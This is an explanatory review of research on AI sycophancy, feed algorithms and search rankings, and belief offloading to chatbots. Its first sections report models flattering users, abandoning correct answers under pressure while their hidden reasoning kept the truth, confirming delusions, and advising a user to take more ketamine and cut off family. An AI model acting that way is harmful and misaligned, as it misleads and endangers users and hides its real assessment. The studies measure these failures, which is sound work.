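Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how readily 11 leading models side with their users (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had voted against the author. On average, the models sided with the author in 51% of cases. When given statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed 47% of them.

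The researchers then had 800 people recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it over eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger when another 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

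People rated the affirming chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The second group trusted the source less, but its affirmation influenced them just as much.

But the experiments compared a chatbot that affirmed people with one that told them they were wrong, so part of the difference must come from the disapproval. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include one, in an experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation, people did not blame the other person more with the sycophantic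 chatbot than with the neutral one, and they were no worse at seeing that person's side.

Their main study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day about topics such as relationships and careers, and the rest had no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but no more certain than those with the neutral one. They also did not rate themselves more highly against the average person, although Rathje and colleagues had found that effect after single conversations. These null results are reassuring only if the neutral chatbot did not itself raise users' confidence. If its users took balance for approval, both groups may have become surer of themselves.

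Ibrahim and colleagues did find changes in whom people wanted to turn to with personal problems. Most still preferred friends and family to the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say its advice was the most objective.

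This may matter more for epistemic agency than any single verdict on a quarrel, because choosing whom to ask is part of directing an inquiry. A brother who was at the birthday party can tell the woman something she doesn't know, unlike a chatbot that has heard only her account. The measured shift is small, though, and people in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as before.

### How sycophantic are current models?

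How a chatbot's agreement affects beliefs depends on what counts as sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests: whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it repeats the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image no matter what. A model could do well on one test and badly on another.

To measure which arguments models mention, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies, including some as recent as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The average imbalance was close to that of the standard chatbot in their experiment. Sycophancy on this measure has shown no significant trend since 2024.

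Models fail much more dramatically when a user keeps disagreeing with them. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked models 100 questions that contained a false assumption and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype was true. A second AI model then played a mistaken user who never gives in, challenging each answer with a new one-sentence argument. A model "collapsed" if it asserted the false claim or stereotype as true, without conditions.

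| Model | False assumption: within 5 turns | within 25 turns | Stereotype: within 5 turns | within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model failed to answer correctly before anyone objected. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which might have biased the results in its favour, though its verdicts matched a human's on 88% of a sample.

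Few of the collapses happened because the model lacked the correct answer. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and where Tang and colleagues could read this reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek V4 Pro had explained that the sensors detect metal, but it gave in on the twelfth turn. In its written reasoning, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. A real user would have seen only the agreement and could easily have thought the model had been persuaded.

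Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns without conceding anything, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Researchers also mostly test models through developer APIs, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that they hardly ever test the apps and websites where people talk to chatbots.

Chatbots may move towards a user's view even when the user doesn't argue for it. *AI Pandering* used AI models to play people with various political outlooks, who talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. A user who compared answers with a like-minded friend would find them similar, and might well take that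 as confirmation.

### A million and a half real conversations

Experiments assign people a chatbot and usually a topic. To see what happens when people choose for themselves, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, they used AI models to read the conversations. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales.

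Two of the scales concern beliefs and judgements. "Reality distortion potential" is the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs. It is moderate when the chatbot validates a questionable belief or gives biased information, and severe when it confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information. "Value judgment distortion potential" arises when someone hands control of their moral judgements to the chatbot. It is moderate when they regularly ask for moral verdicts, such as whether they are a good person, and severe when they rely on the chatbot systematically ("I only trust your ethical guidance").

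Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe value judgement distortion potential was rarer, but still more common than one in 10,000. A third category covered handing over decisions and actions. Across all three categories, moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software.

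In 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the distortion usually began with the user. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright invention was rare. The distortion was most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and most of these conversations became more distorted as they went on. In some of the worst, Claude answered claims of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED".

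In 0.048% of all conversations, the classifier found signs that a user had adopted a false belief (for example, "you've opened my eyes") or had acted on one. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them still expressed the belief rather than regret.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it. User ratings can therefore reveal a harm that users have noticed, but not a false belief that they still hold. Training models on these ratings could also make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 prompts designed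 to invite replies with this potential for distortion, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged them much.

The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

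A transcript is weak evidence about belief. It doesn't show what a user thought before the conversation or whether any change of mind lasted, and the researchers didn't track users across conversations. "You've opened my eyes" may be sincere, polite or sarcastic. The classifier also can't check most of the claims that matter. If a woman writes that her partner is manipulating her and Claude agrees, the agreement is reckless because Claude has only her account, but she may be right. Regret appears in the data only if the user returns to the same conversation to express it, which is one reason the researchers think they undercounted actual harm.

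The classifier's accuracy is also uncertain. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks, as Chandra and colleagues recount from press reports, he believed he was "trapped in a false universe" and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, but he survived. Another user, Allan Brooks, became convinced over long conversations with a chatbot that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

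Torres and Brooks both eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering them, but carried on. Their cases suggest that knowing about sycophancy doesn't necessarily protect people. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, even a user who allowed for flattery from the start could still spiral, though less often than a naive one. Torres and Brooks became suspicious only after taking a great deal of agreement at face value, and late suspicion doesn't automatically undo the confidence gained from earlier replies. Some people also notice sycophancy and don't mind it. In one study that Chandra and colleagues cite, a participant described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

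Sycophancy is a plausible cause of such spirals. The simulations show that it could produce them even in a careful reasoner, and the Claude transcripts contain the same pattern of escalating claims and repeated confirmation. But neither shows what would have happened to a particular person without a chatbot. In Torres's case, ketamine could also have contributed, and the chatbot's advice to take more of it makes the two causes hard to separate. Long conversations may also be partly a symptom of early delusions that drive people to talk to a chatbot for hours.

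The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of this kind, and Chandra and colleagues report that serious ones have been linked to at least 14 deaths. These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. People have to recognise what happened and report it, so many cases must be missing, and press coverage will bring in more reports even if nothing else changes. Some people would also have developed delusions without a chatbot. If one person in 10,000 does so each year for unrelated reasons, a billion chatbot users would include 100,000 such people a year, and many of them would talk to their chatbot about their beliefs.

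To estimate a rate, researchers would have to count new cases in a defined group of users and compare them with new cases among similar people who don't use chatbots. The Claude figures don't provide a rate because they count conversations, not people. One man in a spiral might account for dozens of the conversations in a week's sample, while thousands of other users might each have one strange exchange and forget about it.

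## Do recommender feeds and search rankings change what people believe?

Feeds and search engines influence people mainly by choosing and ordering what others have written. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser argued that personalisation was giving each person a private universe of information. He noticed that posts by his conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed because he clicked more often on links from his liberal friends. When two friends searched Google for "BP" after the company's 2010 oil spill, one got news about the spill and the other got investment information. Pariser stressed that people don't choose to enter such a bubble and can't see what it leaves out. Their past clicks shape what they see next, so they may get stuck in what he called a "you loop".

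His hypothesis combines three claims: feeds narrow the range of posts people see, this narrower range changes what they believe, and they then find it harder to revise those beliefs (lock-in). Each claim could be true without the next. Lock-in matters most for Claire, who is trying to give up a racist belief, and researchers have tested it least.

### How narrow are people's feeds?

In the summer of 2020, the median American Facebook user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, calculated this from data on all active adult users in the country. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Most users therefore saw more from their own side, but few saw nothing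 from the other. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

These figures don't show how much of the lean comes from the algorithm, because people tend to befriend people like themselves anyway. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports an experiment that gives a better idea. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the feed for users with Facebook's algorithm and 48.1% for users who saw the newest posts first. Opposing sources also supplied slightly more with the algorithm, 20.7% compared with 18.7%. The algorithm therefore showed people a smaller share from sources in the middle, but the ratio of like-minded to opposing sources was about 2.6 to 1 in both groups.

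The evidence on YouTube conflicts. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which researchers used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube steered right-wing users towards extreme content. In another audit, bots copied the viewing histories of real users and then switched to moderate videos, and the recommendations quickly stopped reflecting the extreme history. This is evidence against lock-in, at least for someone who has already decided to watch something else.

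### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Academics working with Meta ran the first large experiments on whether changing a feed changes beliefs, using Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. They tested a chronological feed, which the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen had suggested as an improvement, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies*. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting users this feed for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but the feed had no significant effect on their political knowledge, positions on issues or affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party). The experiment could detect a change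 in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble more directly. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they studied 23,377 Facebook users, ranking all content from like-minded sources lower in some users' feeds and leaving the other feeds unchanged. This reduced the share of content from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. Most of the replacement content came from sources in the middle, while the share from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. They found no measurable effect on eight measures, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

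The treatment was weaker than it sounds. People in the treated group saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143, but if about 7% of those posts were political, they missed only three or four political posts a day. They were also more likely than the control group to like, share or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw. Everyone in the experiment had also already been using Facebook, some for years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that removing like-minded posts may not undo the effects of earlier exposure, and that adding more of them might have had a larger effect.

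In a companion experiment that Iyer summarises, researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Participants then saw less content from untrustworthy sources, but also less political news, and they knew less about recent events. Their polarisation didn't change.

Researchers have since disputed whether the Meta experiments tested the platform's normal algorithm. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, while the chronological-feed experiment was running. These measures would have made the comparison group's feed unusually low in misinformation. The objection matters most for the finding that the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two-thirds, because the algorithm's apparent protection against misinformation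 may have been temporary. It matters less for the finding on attitudes, although a feed with unusually little misinformation would also make any harm from the algorithm harder to detect.

Michael Wagner, appointed by the project to monitor the collaboration, thought Meta's influence on the agenda had made the researchers less independent, but he called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent". His criticism is more about which questions the researchers could ask than whether they answered them correctly.

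### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues built their own video site to avoid depending on a platform, and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations. Across four experiments between 2021 and 2024, 8,883 Americans watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, people watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. Some participants saw three recommendations on the same side as the video they had just watched and one on the other side, while the rest saw an even split. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

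In three experiments by Liu and colleagues, slanted YouTube recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their views. One experiment found small shifts on a policy scale from 0 to 1: conservatives moved 0.03 in a conservative direction, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The other effects on policy views were indistinguishable from zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that their results are hard to reconcile with claims that YouTube radicalises its users on a large scale, though they can't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small, susceptible group.

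However, the slanted recommendations changed viewing only slightly. Liberals who got them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced ones, and conservatives who got them chose liberal videos 12 points less often than conservatives with balanced ones. Over four choices, that is a difference of about a quarter of a video for liberals and half a video for conservatives. This change is too small to show much about whether watching mostly one side changes beliefs.

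The fourth experiment was a stronger test of the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become more extreme as a person keeps watching. Liu and colleagues gave 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage, which either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Rising extremity made no detectable difference, but moderates who watched conservative videos ended up modestly more conservative than those who watched liberal ones. The researchers had to construct the increasingly extreme sequences themselves because real YouTube recommendations after an extreme video tended to be slightly more moderate.

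### Hostile posts on X

A feed can also affect people through the tone of its posts, whatever their source. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested this on X, without the company's help, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could alter their feeds. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. After leaving the feeds unaltered for three days, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down in some people's feeds and adding more of them to others'. Each group had its own control group with unaltered feeds.

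The effects were small but in the expected directions. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers equate either shift to about three years' change in American partisan hostility. People also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling if they saw more of these posts, and less if they saw fewer, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

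One treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%, yet their effects were about the same size. That fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that adding provocative content has a larger effect than removing it, but both estimates are too imprecise to confirm this or rule it out.

The new ordering changed participants' feelings, though they hadn't chosen it and almost three-quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "basically you can't notice anything", and pointed out that the extension had removed no posts. Participants could still scroll down to the demoted ones.

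Warmth towards a party isn't a belief, so this experiment doesn't directly test any of Pariser's claims. It may still be relevant to lock-in, because someone who has come to dislike the other party may also give its arguments less weight. That would move her towards an echo chamber, where people distrust outside voices. The researchers did not test whether that happened.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

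The Meta experiment showed what happens when existing users lose the algorithm, but not what happens when people start using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied both in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that also included posts from other accounts. The researchers recruited active American users, 76% of whom already used the algorithm, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

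| Feed before and during the experiment | Share of priorities matching Republicans' | Called investigations into Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, then chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic, then algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

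Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative (0.04 to 0.21). That is a third of the immediate effect that one openly persuasive chatbot conversation had on views about universal basic income. Switching it off had an effect of 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

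The effects of switching on and switching off almost certainly differ in size, although finding a significant effect in only one group doesn't prove this by itself. If switching off had simply reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, with a standard error of about 0.05 calculated from the published figures. Chance would produce a sum that far from zero only about four times in a thousand.

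Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts people follow to explain why turning the algorithm off would not reverse its effect. Among users who had switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. New follows also change the chronological feed. If the users who switched had gone back to it, conservative accounts' share of posts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who turned the algorithm off went on following much the same kinds of accounts as before, so their feed still contained what the algorithm had led them to.

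This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, while anti-Zelensky sentiment rose by 7.4, so new follows probably don't explain the whole shift. Posts from accounts that people didn't follow must have contributed too, and those would disappear from a chronological feed. The effect could last only if some of the new opinions survived without those posts. The direct test would be to turn the algorithm on for some users and then off again, but this experiment didn't include that.

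The groups also differed before the experiment began. The chronological feed was not the default, so its users had chosen it, and they were slightly older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but people who want control over their feed might also react differently to losing it. The results in the table partly ease this concern. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed held much the same views as those who had used it all along, as one would expect if the algorithm had already changed long-standing users' views.

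The study offers little evidence that the algorithm narrowed what people saw to their own side. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds to 9.3% in their algorithmic ones, so the algorithm showed Democrats slightly more of the other side. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, and most of the shift in opinion came from this group. The algorithm also cut posts from news organisations by 58% and showed more from political activists. People's views therefore changed because the feed tilted towards conservatives and away from news organisations across both groups, which is a different process from the filter bubble Pariser described.

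X may not have intended its algorithm to move users towards more conservative positions. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm favours engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative at that time and place. In another country it might push people the other way. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may also depend on what a platform's owner wants, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

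### The order of search results

With a search engine, the user at least picks the question. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments, with 4,556 people in the United States and India, on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. In the early experiments, Americans who knew little about Australian politics spent up to 15 minutes researching two candidates for prime minister on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, and the researchers varied only the order, so that pages favouring one candidate, the other or neither came first.

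Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. The percentage is the growth in the favoured candidate's support, so if 50 people in 100 leaned towards him beforehand, a 20% shift means 60 did afterwards. When the researchers put one page for the other candidate near the top, people did not notice the bias. In the last experiment, with undecided voters during India's 2014 election, the shift was around 10%.

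These experiments isolate the effect of order well because everyone had access to the same information. But most participants had no earlier opinion of the candidates and no other source to consult, and they stated their preference immediately after searching. Real voters see advertisements, talk to their families and often recognise the candidates' names. The experiments also show what a biased ranking could do, but they don't show that any search engine has one, and Google denied ever re-ranking results to sway its users. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles on Google. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study, led by Robertson himself, in which people chose to engage with more partisan news than Google's results had shown them.

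### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Length | Which claims it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithmic and chronological feeds, among existing users | 3 months | Narrowing and belief change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A normal feed and one with a third less like-minded content | 3 months | Belief change |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted and balanced recommendations; rising and constant extremity | About 23 minutes | Belief change |
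| Piccardi and colleagues | More, fewer or the usual number of hostile posts | 7 days | None directly, since it measured feelings |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Switching the algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | Narrowing and belief change; lock-in indirectly |
| Epstein and Robertson | The same search results in different orders | Up to 15 minutes | Belief change |

Three months of a changed Facebook feed had no detectable effect on hostility between parties, while a week of a changed X feed did. The content that changed explains this difference better than the length of exposure. In the Facebook study, Nyhan and colleagues selected posts by the politics of their source, so their treatment removed only about one uncivil post a day. In the X study, Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility, and for one group moved them so far down the feed that people saw 91% fewer of them.

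The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with roughly 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook. The definitions of political content aren't identical, but the gap is so wide that changing the algorithm must alter far more political content on X than on Facebook.

Results also depend on which beliefs a study measures. Party loyalty barely changes in seven weeks, but opinions about a current investigation or a foreign leader can. Gauthier and colleagues found effects only on these more changeable opinions, which the Meta experiments mostly didn't measure, and only in people who were new to the algorithm. The Meta result may therefore mean that Facebook's algorithm had no effect on beliefs, or that it had already affected users' beliefs before the experiments began.

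Almost none of this research measures epistemic agency directly. Researchers could test lock-in by keeping people on different feeds for some months, then showing them all the same good evidence against something they believe and seeing who revises that belief. None of these experiments did that. The closest evidence comes from X, where the algorithm changed which accounts people followed, and so where they would get information later. A user who follows an activist the algorithm showed her has decided for herself where to get information, and she may be glad she did. But she chose from a selection X had ranked for her, and she still follows the activist after returning to the chronological feed.

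## What is lost when people let AI do their judging?

A feed chooses what people read but leaves them to judge it. With a chatbot, they can hand over the judging too, by asking which side of an argument is right. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for letting an outside system form, maintain or revise a belief. The paper treats this as a special case of cognitive offloading, which is using something outside one's head to save mental effort, such as storing passwords on a computer. Offloading a belief has wider effects than offloading a password, because people reason from their beliefs and act on them.

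### When does a belief count as offloaded?

Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions. First, the person must adopt the belief at least partly because of how the AI framed, summarised or recommended it. Second, she must reason from the belief or act on it. Third, her thinking and behaviour must stay in line with the AI's answer after the conversation ends. In one of their examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. She keeps shopping there and comes to see herself as a Waitrose sort of person, although her own priorities would have led her to the cheaper Aldi. If she had asked about price and quality, compared the shops and chosen one herself, she would have offloaded only the search.

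Suppose a voter who is unsure about rent control asks a chatbot for the best arguments on each side and then makes up her mind. Guingrich and colleagues call this delegation, because she keeps the final say. But she may still meet their three conditions for letting the AI judge for her. She meets the dependence condition if the chatbot's framing affected her conclusion, and they accept that this can happen while she feels she decided for herself. She meets the other two if she votes on that conclusion and sticks to it. Asking for both sides protects her only if the summary is fair, and every model that Giannouris and colleagues tested shifted its wording towards an assigned objective.

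Suppose instead that she asks which side is right, and the chatbot answers that rent control does more harm than good. She repeats this to friends, votes accordingly and still believes it a year later. If she believes it because the chatbot said so, she has clearly offloaded the belief. But she might have been convinced by the chatbot's reasons, so the wording of her question doesn't show whether she offloaded it. A better test is whether she would still believe it if the main study behind the answer turned out to be wrong but the chatbot gave the same answer. If she would, she has offloaded the belief, and she may not even remember the reasons.

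The definition requires all three conditions, but Guingrich and colleagues write that the first two may be enough. The third, lasting conformity, works better as a measure of how serious the offloading is than as a requirement. A voter who defers to a chatbot on election day and forgets the subject by the weekend has still voted on the chatbot's judgement. Some offloaded beliefs also lead to others. A voter who lets a chatbot decide which newspapers are reliable may go on to accept much of what those newspapers print.

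The definition also covers ordinary trust in a doctor. A patient believes that she has high blood pressure because her doctor told her so, takes the tablets and still believes it a year later. Guingrich and colleagues intend the dependence condition to exclude ordinary testimony. They argue that an AI system generates or frames a belief that the person would not have produced independently, rather than merely passing one on. A diagnosis fits that description too, because the doctor combines symptoms, test results and years of training into a conclusion that the patient could not have reached. Belief offloading therefore can't be bad in itself unless trusting doctors is also bad.

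### Learning from a summary

Melumad and Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments, with 10,462 people in total, on what happens when people read a summary instead of searching. Hedrih's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (2026) describes several of the designs. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They read about it using either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote the friend some advice. In the second, the researchers showed 1,979 people the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a single summary.

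People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was also shorter and more alike. Price (2025), in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*, reports that 1,501 evaluators, who read some of the advice without knowing how the writers had learned, rated the advice based on AI summaries lower. In the second experiment, both groups had the same facts, which suggests that the difference comes from skipping the work of putting an answer together.

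Adding links to the summaries did not close the gap. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that only about one in four of the roughly 800 people in a test clicked a link. However, Melumad and Yun judged depth of learning mainly by what people said they had learned and the advice they wrote, which only indirectly measure what they knew.

*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) tested the knowledge of people who spent eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google and kept a diary of how they did it. Google users described checking a claim against another source in 19% of their diary entries and judging whether a source was credible in 31%. For ChatGPT users, the figures were 3% and 0%. Part of this gap comes from the tools themselves, since someone reading a single answer has no list of sources to choose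 from.

On the final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 points out of 17 and the Google group averaged 12.9, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished, so the study is better evidence about how people search than about how much they learn.

### Following right and wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people notice when a chatbot is wrong. They used seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some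 puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates how far the chatbot misled them, because many people would have given the same tempting wrong answer without it. Their scores are a better measure of its effect. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

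Since the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people with access to it solved roughly 51% of the puzzles, about 5 points more than people working alone, but their confidence was nearly 12 points higher (77.0% compared with 65.3%). In a later experiment that measured confidence on each puzzle, people were about as sure of their answers when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a July 2026 paper, reports a related effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

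Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". To see whether people would be more careful with something at stake, they ran another experiment with 450 people. They paid some of them 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right.

| Share of puzzles solved | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
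|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| With access, when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| With access, when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Reward and feedback raised the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, so they still followed more than half. But people offered a reward also did much better without the chatbot. As a result, people given wrong answers by the chatbot did about 12 points worse than people working alone when there was no reward or feedback, and about 19 points worse when there was. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it gives no sign that greater care removed the harm.

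### Poorer performance or lost skill?

Someone who gets a puzzle wrong while using a chatbot may still be able to solve it alone, so researchers have to take the AI away to measure ability. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their best-controlled experiment on fractions, with 585 participants after exclusions, some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and it had been given the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for those who had worked without it.

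Most of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. The session took about 15 minutes, and people who asked for answers got less practice at fractions. The experiment therefore shows that AI can interfere with learning, and perhaps make people less inclined to try, but it doesn't show that anyone permanently lost a skill.

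Findings on longer use are mixed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students retained less mathematics with generative AI, a decline that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had not produced. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to work out what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do both. But *The calculator analogy* cites four large reviews from 2025 that found generally positive effects on achievement and knowledge, though one found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy. The same paper notes that there are no studies yet of long-term effects.

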